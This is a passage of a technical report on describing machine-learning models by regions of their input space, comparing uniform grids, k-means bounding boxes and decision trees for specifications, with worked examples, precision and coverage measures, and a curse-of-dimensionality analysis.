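# Describing a model's behaviour by regions of its input space: uniform grids, k-means clusters and label-aware trees compared

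## What does it mean to describe a model's behaviour by regions?

A machine-learning model takes a list of numbers, called features, as input and returns either a class, such as "benign" or "attack", or a quantity, such as the speed of a network connection. The input space is the set of all inputs the model can receive, with one axis for each feature. Describing a model by regions means choosing parts of this space and making one statement about the model's outputs in each part. Researchers use these descriptions to explain opaque models or to find where they fail, and some check the descriptions with verification software.

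The list depends on how one draws the regions. A uniform grid cuts every feature into the same number of equal-width intervals, and each cell becomes a region. K-means sorts data points into k clusters to minimise the squared distances to the cluster centres, and each region is the bounding box of a cluster, the smallest box that contains all its points. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data in two, each time at the value of one feature that makes the labels on either side as uniform as possible, and its final parts, the leaves, become the regions. In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) applied all three methods to four data sets, where the tree did best on three, and attached a statistical guarantee to each region.

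The more familiar way to describe a model is with a single average, such as accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the output is right. If the inputs fall into groups, overall accuracy equals $\sum_j w_j a_j$, where $w_j$ is the share of inputs in group $j$ and $a_j$ is the accuracy in that group. Large groups therefore dominate overall accuracy, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out.

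Overall accuracy can conceal large differences between regions, as a study of chest X-rays shows. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart. It was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. When they sorted the images into 15 groups with a clustering method, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. Part of that spread may come from the share of patients with an enlarged heart, which varied from 8% to 61% between groups. But sensitivity, the share of true cases that the network flags, does not depend on that share in the same way, and it ranged from 10% to 98%. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network flagged nearly everybody. In another group, its accuracy was 89%, above the overall figure, but it missed nine in ten enlarged hearts. The smallest group held 223 images, 1% of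 the test set, so getting every one of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

A model that performs well on average can also behave oddly in ways that one could describe in a sentence, if one knew where to look. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites two cases from earlier work. Pensieve, a network that picks the bitrate for streaming video, systematically avoided two of its six bitrates. Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data packets, under certain conditions kept lowering its rate to the minimum even though the connection was excellent.

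### Boxes and specifications

No list of bounds defines the X-ray groups, because Bissoto and colleagues found them by clustering representations that neural networks had computed from the images. Someone therefore has to work out afterwards what the members of each group have in common. The published descriptions of seven of the fifteen groups contain the word "unknown". A region with explicit bounds on the input features doesn't need this step, at least where the features mean something to the reader.

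Verification researchers have a formal object for this, the specification. It pairs a region $R$ with an output constraint $Y$, and for a model $f$ it reads

$$\text{for every } x:\quad x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y.$$

The constraint $Y$ may be one label, a set of labels or an interval of values. In general $R$ can have any shape, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) requires only a condition on the input and a condition on the output. Jin and colleagues restrict $R$ to a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each feature, $R = [l_1,u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n,u_n]$.

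One reason to use boxes is that an engineer can read one and quickly agree or disagree with it. Chaudhary and colleagues generated this one for video streaming. If the buffer holds 4.0 to 5.0 seconds of video, the last two downloads took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds each and the one before took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds, then the bitrate must be 300 or 750 kilobits per second, the two lowest available. The buffer is nearly empty and downloads are slow, so the player should request small files.

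Some experimental evidence suggests that readers can understand statements of this kind. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) showed 33 people if-then rules that approximated a neural network for diagnosing depression, and asked what the network would do with, say, a woman aged 65. Readers of rules that first named a region and then gave the logic inside it answered 94.5% of the questions correctly, in 160 seconds on average. Readers of a long chain of "else if" conditions answered 83.7% correctly and took 368 seconds. The study is small, and because all its participants read rules, it compares ways of writing rules but does not test boxes against pictures or prose.

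The other reason is that verification tools accept boxes. Such a tool takes a network, a region of inputs and a statement about the outputs, and tries either to prove that the statement holds at every point of the region or to find a counterexample. VNN-LIB, the common file format for these queries, began with something very close to a box. The sample query in Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), *VNN-LIB 2.0*, consists of bounds on the inputs followed by a bound on the outputs. Version 2.0 also allows queries about several networks at once and about hidden layers, but plain boxes remain in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe one benchmark made up partly of pairs of input and output intervals, and another, from the aerospace firm Collins, in which a prediction of a component's remaining life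 must stay within an expected range for given input ranges. The competition's files describe a counterexample to the property, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input can match the description.

If the true boundary between two classes slants across two features, only many small boxes arranged like a staircase can follow it. Jin and colleagues list this limited expressiveness among the weaknesses of their method.

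The definition uses the words "for every", but a region drawn from data nearly always has exceptions. If we use the pair $(R, Y)$ as a summary, it holds for some share of the inputs in $R$, and we must measure that share. If we use it as a requirement, the network must satisfy it at every point of the box, including points unlike anything in the data. The same specification can be used either way, but one that is a decent summary may be a poor requirement.

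### What the labels are

The examples from here on use a data set small enough to check by hand. It has two features and 16 points, one for each combination of four values of $x_1$ and four values of $x_2$. The label is A if $x_1$ is below 0.3 and B otherwise.

| | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 0.2$ | $x_1 = 0.4$ | $x_1 = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 3.0$ | A | A | B | B |
| $x_2 = 2.9$ | A | A | B | B |
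| $x_2 = 0.1$ | A | A | B | B |
| $x_2 = 0$ | A | A | B | B |

Only $x_1$ matters to the label, while the widest gap between points lies along $x_2$.

Suppose these are the true labels, and a model outputs A for every input. A list of regions for the true labels needs two entries, split at $x_1 = 0.3$. A list for the model's outputs needs only one entry, A everywhere. A list for the model's errors needs two, "right" below 0.3 and "wrong" above. All three lists are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for another will be misled.

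Jin and colleagues summarise the labels recorded in a data set. In their network-speed task, the features are four past speeds of an uplink and the label is the next measured speed. They draw the regions without using a neural network, then train a small one on the same data and use a verifier to check whether it satisfies the resulting specification. The network sometimes violates it. In one counterexample, the four past speeds rise steadily and the specification requires the rise to continue, but the network predicts a substantial drop.

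If they had drawn the regions from the network's own outputs, that drop would have been part of the behaviour to describe, and a good summary would have included it. To describe what a network does, one must therefore replace each recorded label with the network's output for the same input, but the rest of the procedure can stay the same. An advantage of using outputs is that one can query a model at as many inputs as one likes, including inputs for which nobody knows the right answer. Agreement between the regions and the model is called fidelity, whether or not the model's predictions are true. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) defines it as a close match with the opaque model's predictions.

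People do confuse a model's output with the true answer. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for explaining which features drive a model's predictions. About 42.5% of the papers treated the explanation of the model as evidence about the world behind the data. In simulations where they knew the true relationship, Wang and colleagues found that the explanations could be wrong about it even when the model predicted well. SHAP and LIME score features rather than draw regions, but inferring the true answer from the model's output is equally unsafe with regions.

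Some applications have no true label to record. Nobody can say, for example, which bitrate is correct for a given state of a video stream. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore use the outputs of older, hand-written algorithms that engineers already trust. They present the resulting specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements, since a network may well be right to depart from them.

Describing a model's errors requires labelling each point "right" or "wrong" by comparing the model's output with the true label. If the description then lists no bad regions, the result is hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026), on audits of clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations for a clean result, which looks the same in each case: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

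### How a region gets its output constraint

Jin and colleagues use the same method to describe a region however they drew it. They collect the data points inside and drop the region if there are none. They then give the majority label for classes, or the interval within one standard deviation of the mean for quantities.

Chaudhary and colleagues instead use a constraint listing every output that occurred among the observations behind the region. To keep the lists short, they cap the number of outputs and build regions only from observations that fit under the cap.

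The majority rule and the listing rule treat a mixed region differently. The lower half of the 16-point data set, where $x_2$ is at most 0.1, holds four points labelled A and four labelled B, so its purity, the share of points with the most common label, is 50%. The majority rule has to pick one label, and half the points then contradict the statement. The listing rule gives "A or B", which is uninformative because no point can contradict it. Mixing causes errors under the majority rule but an empty constraint under the listing rule, so a low error count means much less under the listing rule. One of the published video specifications is nearly as uninformative. For a buffer of 10.9 to 12.3 seconds and moderate download times, it allows five of the six bitrates. It excludes only the lowest, which is a sensible exclusion.

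Under the interval rule, a region can have many errors even when its values vary only because of noise. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them lie more than one standard deviation from the mean and break the constraint, and drawing the regions better cannot reduce that share. A region that mixes very different values, however, can have no errors. If half the values are 0 and half are 10, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 5, and the interval from 0 to 10 contains every point.

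The majority rule is close to useless for describing errors. Even the worst of the fifteen X-ray groups had an accuracy of 61%, so the rule would label every group "right" and the model would appear to have no faults. It is more natural to describe each region by its error rate.

### Tiling the space or boxing the data

A grid and a tree both start with the whole space and cut it into regions that do not overlap and together fill it. Bounding boxes are drawn around the data, and whatever lies between or beyond them belongs to no region. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Space Partitions*, a survey of random partitions, Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction between cutting-based strategies and a bounding strategy. They argue that bounding avoids unnecessary regions. A cut made to separate points in a crowded part of the space also runs through the empty parts, so a model of credit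 risk ends up with separate regions for very young people with very high salaries, of whom there are hardly any.

On the 16 points, a tree that cuts $x_1$ at 0.3 gives two regions, and every possible input falls in one of them. Boxes drawn around the two classes run from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.4 to 1.0 along $x_1$, so an input at 0.3 falls in neither. The rule behind the labels puts the boundary at 0.3, but the 16 points alone would fit any boundary between 0.2 and 0.4, so a summary that leaves this gap uncovered arguably reflects the evidence better.

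In the algorithms of Jin and colleagues, tree leaves start with bounds of minus and plus infinity, which the cuts then narrow, so the outermost leaves extend without limit. A leaf labelled "benign" may therefore apply to inputs a thousand times larger than any in the data. The algorithms limit the grid to the range of the data and remove its empty cells, so in practice it leaves gaps too.

Boxes can also overlap. K-means clusters do not, because each point belongs to its nearest centre, but the borders between them may slant, so upright boxes drawn around them can overlap. If one box has the label A and the other B, no output can satisfy both in the area they share. Jin and colleagues count a data point there as correct only if its label meets every constraint that applies, so under the majority rule each such point counts as an error. A verifier given both boxes would be bound to find a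 counterexample, and the fault would lie in the specifications. Lakkaraju and Caruana settle such conflicts in favour of the rule that agrees more often with the model, and give points that no rule covers a default label.

### Measures of a good list

This report uses four quantities throughout. The first two, precision and coverage, are measured on $n$ new data points that were not used to draw the regions. Suppose $c$ of these points fall in at least one region, and $m$ of those $c$ meet every constraint that applies to them. Precision is $m/c$, the share of covered points for which the list is right. Coverage is $c/n$, the share of points to which the list applies. Tightness is how little the output constraint allows, compared with all possible outputs, so a constraint that allows one class out of nine is tighter than one that allows eight. The number of regions is the length of the list,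 which matters because someone may have to read it.

Terms vary between papers. *MAnchors* (2025), which covers a method for explaining single predictions by rules, uses "precision" and "coverage" much as this report does, with the model's own prediction as the label. Chaudhary and colleagues call these "confidence" and "support" when they test their specifications. Jin and colleagues report precision and recall, which they define as $m/(m + n - c)$, and combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean. Their recall leaves out points that the list covers but gets wrong, so it is 100% for any list without gaps that gets at least one point right, however many of the statements are false.

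A useless summary can score perfectly on any one of the four measures. Suppose new points are spread evenly over the rectangle that the 16 points span and are labelled by the same rule. Six possible summaries then score as follows.

| Summary | Precision | Coverage | Labels allowed per region | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere: A or B | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Everywhere: B | 70% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
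| $x_1$ up to 0.05: A | 100% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| A box of zero size at each of the 16 points, with its label | undefined | 0% | 1 | 16 |
| $x_1$ from 0 to 0.2: A; from 0.4 to 1.0: B | 100% | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1$ below 0.3: A; otherwise: B | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2 |

"A or B everywhere" has perfect precision, coverage and length, but it rules out neither label, and only its poor tightness shows this. "B everywhere" is as tight as a constraint can be, covers everything in one line and is right 70% of the time, because 70% of the new points are labelled B. The narrow region up to 0.05 is always right but covers almost no points. The sixteen boxes of zero size would have perfect precision and coverage on the 16 points that produced them, but they apply to no new points. This is why the measurements use held-out data, which was not used to draw the regions.

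Jin and colleagues discard loose specifications before they measure anything. A specification of a class must name exactly one class, and the interval for a quantity must be no wider than a set fraction of the full range of values, 20% in their experiments. Chaudhary and colleagues also try to keep the total volume of the boxes small, since a large box restricts the output at many inputs nobody has observed. But smaller boxes are less likely to cover new points.

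A shorter list of regions tends to describe the model less precisely. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) aims for as few rules as possible but notes that rules with high fidelity typically need more conditions. The size of this trade-off depends on the method. On the depression data, Lakkaraju and Caruana's rules needed only five neighbourhoods to match the network on about 85% of cases, while LIME needed about twenty.

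## How does a uniform grid work, and why do extra inputs defeat it?

The user of a uniform grid chooses only the number of intervals per feature, $b$. Let $d$ be the number of features and $N$ the number of data points. The version that Jin and colleagues ran has four steps.

1. For each feature, find the smallest and the largest value in the data.
2. Divide the distance between them by $b$ to get the width of one interval.
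3. Form a cell from every combination of one interval per feature. There are $b^d$ of them.
4. Collect the data points in each cell. Drop the cell if it is empty, and otherwise attach the majority label or the interval of values.

In the published pseudocode, each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so that no point falls in two cells. A program that follows this exactly leaves any point with the largest value of a feature outside the grid, so the last interval for each feature must also include its upper end.

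On the 16 points from the previous section, $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 3, so a 2 by 2 grid cuts them at 0.5 and 1.5. The label changes at $x_1 = 0.3$, so each of the two cells on the left holds four points labelled A and two labelled B, both at $x_1 = 0.4$. Both cells get the label A, so the grid mislabels those four B points and is right on the other 12. The cut at $x_2 = 1.5$ doesn't help because $x_2$ has no effect on the label.

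More intervals repair this, at a price. The table again supposes that new points spread evenly over the rectangle and follow the same rule.

| Intervals per feature | Cells | Non-empty cells | Right among the 16 | Precision on new points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 97% | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 93% | 38% |
| 10 | 100 | 8 | 16 | 100% | 8% |

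Four intervals give lower precision than three because the cut at 0.33 happens to be closer to 0.3 than the cut at 0.25. The user chooses how many cuts to make but not where they go. Sabbatini and Calegari (2023) call the position of the splits critical in their slides on grid-based methods in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Workflows for Hypercube- and Clustering-based Knowledge Extractors*. With ten intervals, one cut falls exactly on 0.3 and precision is perfect, but the 16 points occupy only eight cells, and 92% of new points fall where there is no statement to apply.

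The range is also sensitive to outliers. With ten intervals, a seventeenth point at $x_1 = 100$, perhaps a typing error, would make each interval ten units wide. All the original points would then fall in the first interval, and no cut would separate A from B.

### The cost of listing every cell

Jin and colleagues give the running time of their grid as $O(b^d + N)$, proportional to the number of cells plus the number of points. With ten intervals per feature, there are $10^4$ cells for 4 features and $10^{78}$ for 78. Their runs on 78 and 4,096 features timed out. At a billion cells a second, 10 features take ten seconds, 15 take eleven days and 18 take about 32 years. Even with only two intervals per feature, 78 features give $3 \times 10^{23}$ cells, which would take almost ten million years at the same speed.

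All of this cost comes from step 3, and it is easy to avoid. Instead of listing the cells and looking for points in each, a program can go through the points and compute which cell each one belongs to. If feature $p$ starts at $l_p$ and has intervals of width $t_p$, the point $x$ falls in interval number

$$k_p = \left\lfloor \frac{x_p - l_p}{t_p} \right\rfloor .$$

The $d$ interval numbers identify a point's cell, and the program uses them as a key in a hash table, which finds an entry by its key without searching through the rest. The program adds each point to the cell with its key, creating the cell if it doesn't exist yet. This takes $N \times d$ small calculations, and there cannot be more occupied cells than points. The result is the same as the original algorithm's, because that algorithm discards the empty cells.

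For intrusion detection, the task with 78 features, Jin and colleagues evaluated on about 798,000 points, or 30% of the data. They used 60% to draw the regions, which is about 1.6 million points. Storing only the occupied cells would have needed about 125 million calculations, which an ordinary laptop finishes in seconds or at worst minutes. Their time-outs show how much computation it takes to list empty cells, but they aren't evidence about how good a grid's regions would have been on those data.

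### Too few points for too many cells

The regions would probably have been poor, and no amount of programming can fix that. Suppose a million points are spread evenly over the input space and each feature is divided into ten intervals.

| Features | Cells | Mean points per cell | Share of occupied cells with a single point | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^2$ | 10,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | $10^4$ | 100 | 0% | 100% |
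| 6 | $10^6$ | 1 | 58% | 63% |
| 8 | $10^8$ | 0.01 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 0.0001 | 99.995% | 0.01% |

The number of points supporting the statement about each cell falls abruptly, from a hundred with four features to one in almost every occupied cell with eight. A cell with one point has a purity of 100% whatever the data look like, so the list has much the same fault as the sixteen boxes of zero size in the previous section.

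When the labels are a model's outputs, querying the model can supply more data, but the number of queries needed to fill the grid's cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, give this as perhaps the easiest example of the curse of dimensionality. A 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 sample points in two dimensions, and the same precision in $n$ dimensions takes $100^n$. Unlimited access to the model therefore replaces a shortage of data with a shortage of computing time.

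Making the cells bigger also fails, because with many features even a cell that holds little of the data must span most of each feature's range. If the data are evenly spread, a cube that holds a share $s$ of them has sides of length $s^{1/d}$, as a fraction of each feature's range. To hold 1% of the data, the sides must be 0.1 for two features, 0.32 for four, 0.63 for ten and 0.94 for 78. A box that spans 94% of every feature's range is not local in any useful sense. It leaves out only the most extreme values of each feature, but 99% of the data lie outside it because nearly every point has an extreme value in at least one of the 78 features.

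### How much data a given accuracy takes

The two difficulties, cells that are too empty and cells that are too wide, can be put into one formula. Bettinger, Portier and Saumard (2026), in *Pointwise convergence of purely random partition estimators*, prove a bound that holds for any partition drawn without looking at the labels, which includes a uniform grid. They assume that each label is the value of a function $g$ plus random noise of size $\sigma$, and that $g$ is Lipschitz, meaning that between two inputs it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The estimate $\hat g(x)$ is the average label in the cell that contains $x$. If $m$ data points lie in that cell, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$

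$$|\hat g(x) - g(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \log(1/\delta)}{m}} \;+\; L \cdot \text{diameter of the cell}.$$

The first term is the error from noise, which shrinks as the average includes more points. The second is the error from treating $g$ as constant over a cell where it varies.

Now take a grid of cubes with sides of length $h$, on features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The diameter of a cube is $h\sqrt d$, and if the data are evenly spread it holds about $N h^d$ points. Leaving out constants, the error is about

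$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N h^d}} + h .$$

A smaller $h$ reduces the second term and increases the first. The sum is about as small as it can be when the two are equal, and solving $N h^d = h^{-2}$ gives

$$h = N^{-1/(d+2)}, \qquad \text{error} \approx N^{-1/(d+2)} .$$

Halving the error therefore requires $2^{d+2}$ times as much data for $d$ features. That is 16 times as much for two features, 64 times for four, and $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) times for 78.

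The formula also gives the best number of intervals per feature, $b = 1/h = N^{1/(d+2)}$. With 1.6 million points, this is 36 for two features, 11 for four and 1.2 for 78. The constants would shift these numbers somewhat, but 1.2 intervals per feature is effectively no cuts, so the best uniform grid on 78 evenly spread features is a single cell covering everything. Jin and colleagues used ten intervals, close to the formula's 11, for their four-feature task, which also had about 1.6 million points.

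If the labels come from a model that always gives the same output for the same input, they have no noise. The first term then vanishes, and a cell needs only one point. The cell width can go down to about $N^{-1/d}$, and halving the error takes $2^d$ times the data. This helps with two features, where the factor is 4 instead of 16, but with 78 features it is still $2^{78}$ instead of $2^{80}$.

Only part of this problem is specific to the grid. Bettinger and colleagues describe $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ as the minimax rate for Lipschitz functions, which means that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every such function. Trees and neural networks face the same limit if all we know about $g$ is that it is Lipschitz. But a uniform grid does no better when $g$ is simple. The label of the 16 points depends on $x_1$ alone. Adding 76 features that have no effect on the label makes the problem no harder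 in principle, because a method could leave them uncut. A uniform grid cuts every one of them, so the number of cells rises from $b^2$ to $b^{78}$.

### Can better cuts save the grid?

The simplest fix is to give each interval the same number of points instead of the same width. A mistyped value of 100 then has little effect, because it moves each cut by at most one place in the sorted order. On the 16 points, two equal-count intervals put the cut on $x_1$ between 0.2 and 0.4, say at 0.3, and the grid gets all 16 right. This is luck, because both rules ignore the labels and so can't be expected to put a cut where the label changes. If the label changed at 0.7 instead, the equal-width cut at 0.5 would separate the points perfectly and the equal-count cut would get four of them wrong.

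Equal counts on each feature separately still give $b^d$ cells, most of them empty when $d$ is large. An alternative is to equalise the number of points in the cells themselves, by halving the data on one feature, then halving each half on another, and so on. Bettinger and colleagues mention partitions of this type under the name statistically equivalent blocks. No block is ever empty, but dividing 1.6 million points into blocks of 100 allows only about 14 halvings, so with 78 features at least 64 remain uncut in any one block. The blocks are therefore long in nearly every direction, and the second term of the error bound stays large. Because the amount of data limits the number of cuts, the choice of which features to cut matters a great deal.

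#### Cutting only where it is needed

*GridEx* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2021), an algorithm for describing models that output a quantity, cuts the input space more selectively than a uniform grid. It starts from the smallest box around the data, cuts every feature into a few equal parts, usually two or three, and discards the empty cells. In each remaining cell it generates some random inputs, 15 in the paper's experiments, and queries the model on them, so that even a cell with one data point has enough outputs to show how much they vary. A cell is finished if the standard deviation of its outputs is below a threshold. Otherwise GridEx cuts it again in the same way, up to a maximum number of rounds. After each round it also merges neighbouring finished cells, as long as the merged cell stays below the threshold.

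Their worked example has two features and a standard deviation threshold of 2.0. The first round makes four cells, two of them empty. One of the other two has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it is finished. The other has 2.1, so the second round divides it into nine cells. Five of these are empty, three are finished, and the third round divides the remaining one into four. Only one of those four contains data, so the final list has five regions. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest region would have 12 intervals per feature and 144 cells.

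The procedure also helps on the 16 points, if we adapt it to classes and leave out the extra queries. The first round makes the same 2 by 2 grid as before. The two cells on the right contain only B points and merge into one. The two on the left are mixed, and a second round cuts each of them at $x_1 = 0.25$, which separates the A points from the B points. This gives five regions with a precision of 97% and a coverage of 75%. The uniform grid with four intervals, which has the same cut at 0.25, needed six regions and covered 38%.

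But with 78 features, cutting each one into two parts makes $2^{78}$ cells in the first round alone. GridEx therefore has an adaptive mode that chooses the number of parts for each feature by how important it is for the output. Sabbatini and colleagues suggest, for instance, leaving a feature uncut if its importance is below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, cutting it into two parts up to 0.65 and into three above that. If 72 of the 78 features fall below 0.1, five get two parts and one gets three, the first round makes 96 cells. Whether this works depends on the importance scores, which the paper bases on correlation with the output. A feature whose effect rises and then falls can therefore score close to zero and never be cut.

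Sabbatini and colleagues tested GridEx on data with at most 11 features, and a standard decision tree generally predicted more accurately than GridEx did. They warn that the number of cells may grow exponentially if the data fill the whole input space evenly. They also found that cutting into four parts at once predicts no better than cutting into two parts twice, but produces far more regions.

GridEx also keeps one weakness of the uniform grid, because within a round it cuts each feature into parts of equal width. Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Clustering-Based Approaches for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, illustrate this with data that form three separate groups, each of which would fit in its own box. Whether they cut each feature into two, three or four parts, some cells include points from two groups, and the error in those cells is large. GridEx has since been extended to models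 that output classes, but Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, still list the equal-sized parts as its disadvantage.

#### Learning where to cut

Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning*, use a neural network to set the positions of the grid's cuts. They study systems that eventually settle into one of several patterns, such as a fixed point or a repeating cycle. They train a small network to predict this pattern (the label) from the system's starting state (the input), and they constrain its weights so that the places where its output bends form $d$ families of parallel cuts. These cuts make an uneven grid, and training can shift the cuts and tilt the grid.

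They then compared the number of cells with the number in the smallest uniform grid that recovers the regions' correct structure, for example that one of them is a ring. In one family of systems, the boundary is an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, tilted relative to the feature axes.

| Features | Cells in the uniform grid | Cells in the learned grid (mean) | Training runs that recovered the structure |
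|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 23 | 40% |
| 3 | 1,331 | 115 | 18% |
| 4 | 14,641 | 571 | 6% |
| 5 | 161,051 | 2,852 | 4% |

The uniform grid needs about 11 intervals per feature and the learned grid about 5, so with $d$ features they have about $11^d$ and $5^d$ cells. With five features, the uniform grid has more than fifty times as many cells as the learned one. But the learned grid's cell count still grows exponentially, which Gameiro and colleagues say cannot be avoided, and at 78 features it reaches $5^{78}$, or about $3 \times 10^{54}$.

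Part of the gain comes from tilting the grid. When the boundary was a circle, which has no direction to line up with, the learned grid and the uniform grid both needed 25 cells. Tilting also makes the regions harder to read, because a tilted cell is no longer a box. Its bounds apply to weighted sums of features, so an engineer cannot check it feature by feature. For small $d$, one can compensate for the falling success rate by repeating the training, which takes little compute, until a run reaches a low error. But the rate fell from 40% to 4% over three extra features, which is discouraging for anyone considering dozens.

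### Does it help that real data are not evenly spread?

Most of the numbers so far are based on the assumption that the data are evenly spread, but real data with many features almost never are, because features tend to depend on each other. In the network-speed task, if one of the four past speeds is high, the next is probably high too, so the points should lie near a diagonal of the input space and leave many of the $10^4$ cells empty. The number of directions in which the data really vary is called their intrinsic dimension.

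If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$ inside a space of $d$ features, the number of occupied cells grows roughly as $b^k$ rather than $b^d$. The error bound improves in the same way, because the bound of Bettinger and colleagues depends on the features only through the number of points in the cell and the cell's diameter. Repeating the derivation with about $N h^k$ points per occupied cell gives an error of about $N^{-1/(k+2)}$. For 78 features with an intrinsic dimension of 4, halving the error would take 64 times the data, which is a large but not unreasonable increase.

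The GridEx experiments give some evidence that real data leave much of the input space empty. On building energy-efficiency data with eight features, the final boxes filled 9.7% of the space but missed none of the test points, to the precision reported. On wine-quality data with eleven features, they filled 13% and missed 0.1%. If the data had been evenly spread, the boxes would have missed about nine in ten test points. But the boxes filled 84% of the space on gas-turbine data with ten features and 94% on power-plant data with four, so this isn't a general rule. These shares also depend on how finely GridEx cut the space, since large boxes include empty corners.

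ITER, an older method, grows boxes outwards until they fill the input space. On the power-plant data it made 329 boxes, but only 16 contained any training points.

How much low intrinsic dimension helps a uniform grid depends on why the dimension is low. Redundant features are harmless. Dividing an exact copy of another feature, for example, adds no occupied cells. Features that carry only independent noise do add occupied cells, even when the noise is tiny, because the grid divides each feature's own range into $b$ equal parts. With $b = 10$, a sensor reading that varies between 20.00 and 20.01 gets ten intervals, just like one that runs from 0 to 100, and each such noise feature spreads the points over up to ten times as many cells. A grid on a data set with 4 informative features and 74 noise features therefore divides the data along all 78 dimensions.

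One can check which case applies with little computation by building the sparse grid twice, the second time with twice as many intervals per input, and counting the occupied cells each time. If the count grows by a factor of about $2^k$, the intrinsic dimension at that scale is about $k$. The test only works while the cells hold several points each, because the count can't exceed the number of points, $N$. A uniform grid is impractical if nearly every occupied cell holds a single point even with two or three intervals per input, or if a high share of held-out points fall in empty cells.

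Another option is to compute a few new coordinates that capture most of the variation and draw the grid in those. Gameiro and colleagues suggest this for larger systems, using a neural network to find the coordinates. This can make the number of cells manageable, but the bounds then apply to the new coordinates, which may mean nothing to a reader.

### What a grid does well

With two to four features and plenty of data, none of these problems is serious, and a grid has some advantages over cleverer methods. One is that its cells have good proportions. Bettinger and colleagues show that a partition can reach the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions, up to logarithmic factors, only if the longest side of each cell stays within a fixed multiple of the shortest. A uniform grid meets this condition automatically once the features are on a common scale. Trees that cut random features at random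 positions produce some extremely elongated cells, and the exponent in their guaranteed rate falls from $1/(d+2)$ to about $1/(5.5d+2)$.

More important in practice, the cells don't depend on the labels. A team can put an old model and its replacement through the same grid and subtract the results cell by cell. Regions drawn from each model's own outputs would differ between the two models, so the team would first have to work out how they overlap. Fixing the cells in advance also makes it simpler to give each one a valid statistical guarantee. GridEx and the learned grids lack this property because they use the outputs to decide where to cut. Even a plain grid keeps it only if the ranges stay fixed. If next month's data contain a new maximum and the program recomputes the intervals, every cut on that feature moves, so it is better to set the ranges once, for instance from the physical limits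 of a sensor.

A team with many features can still use grids on a few of them at a time. There are 3,003 pairs among 78 features, and a 10 by 10 grid for each pair makes about 300,000 cells. With 1.6 million data points, each cell holds 16,000 on average. These grids will show any behaviour that depends on one or two features, provided the cuts are fine enough, but they can completely miss a pattern that appears only when three features take particular values together.

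## Why do k-means clusters mix labels, and can that be repaired?

With k-means, the user sets the number of regions, $k$, directly, so it does not explode as features are added. The algorithm looks for clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \; \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2 ,$$

the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. It starts from $k$ provisional centres, often $k$ random data points, and alternates two steps.

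1. Assign each point to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of its points.

Neither step can increase the sum, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the process eventually stops. The final sum may not be the lowest possible, so most programs try several starts and keep the best result. One round takes about $kNd$ operations. For intrusion detection, with $k = 1{,}000$ clusters, $N = 1.6$ million points and $d = 78$ features, that is about $10^{11}$ operations, which is manageable, unlike the grid's $10^{78}$ cells.

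Neither the formula nor the two steps use the labels, so shuffling the labels at random would not change the clusters. The sum is small when the clusters are compact, so their borders tend to run through gaps in the data, whether or not the label changes there.

### The 16 points again

Splitting the 16 points at the label boundary, $x_1 = 0.3$, gives a sum of squares of 34.48, while splitting them at the wide gap in $x_2$ gives only 2.28. The best two clusters are therefore the upper and lower halves. Each contains as many A points as B points, so giving each cluster a single label gets only 8 of the 16 points right.

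Adding clusters improves the results slowly. The last column of the table gives the share of new points, spread evenly over the rectangle, that fall inside a bounding box.

| Clusters | Lowest sum of squares | Right among the 16 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.92 | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.28 | 8 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 12 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 12, 14 or 16 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 16 | 0% |

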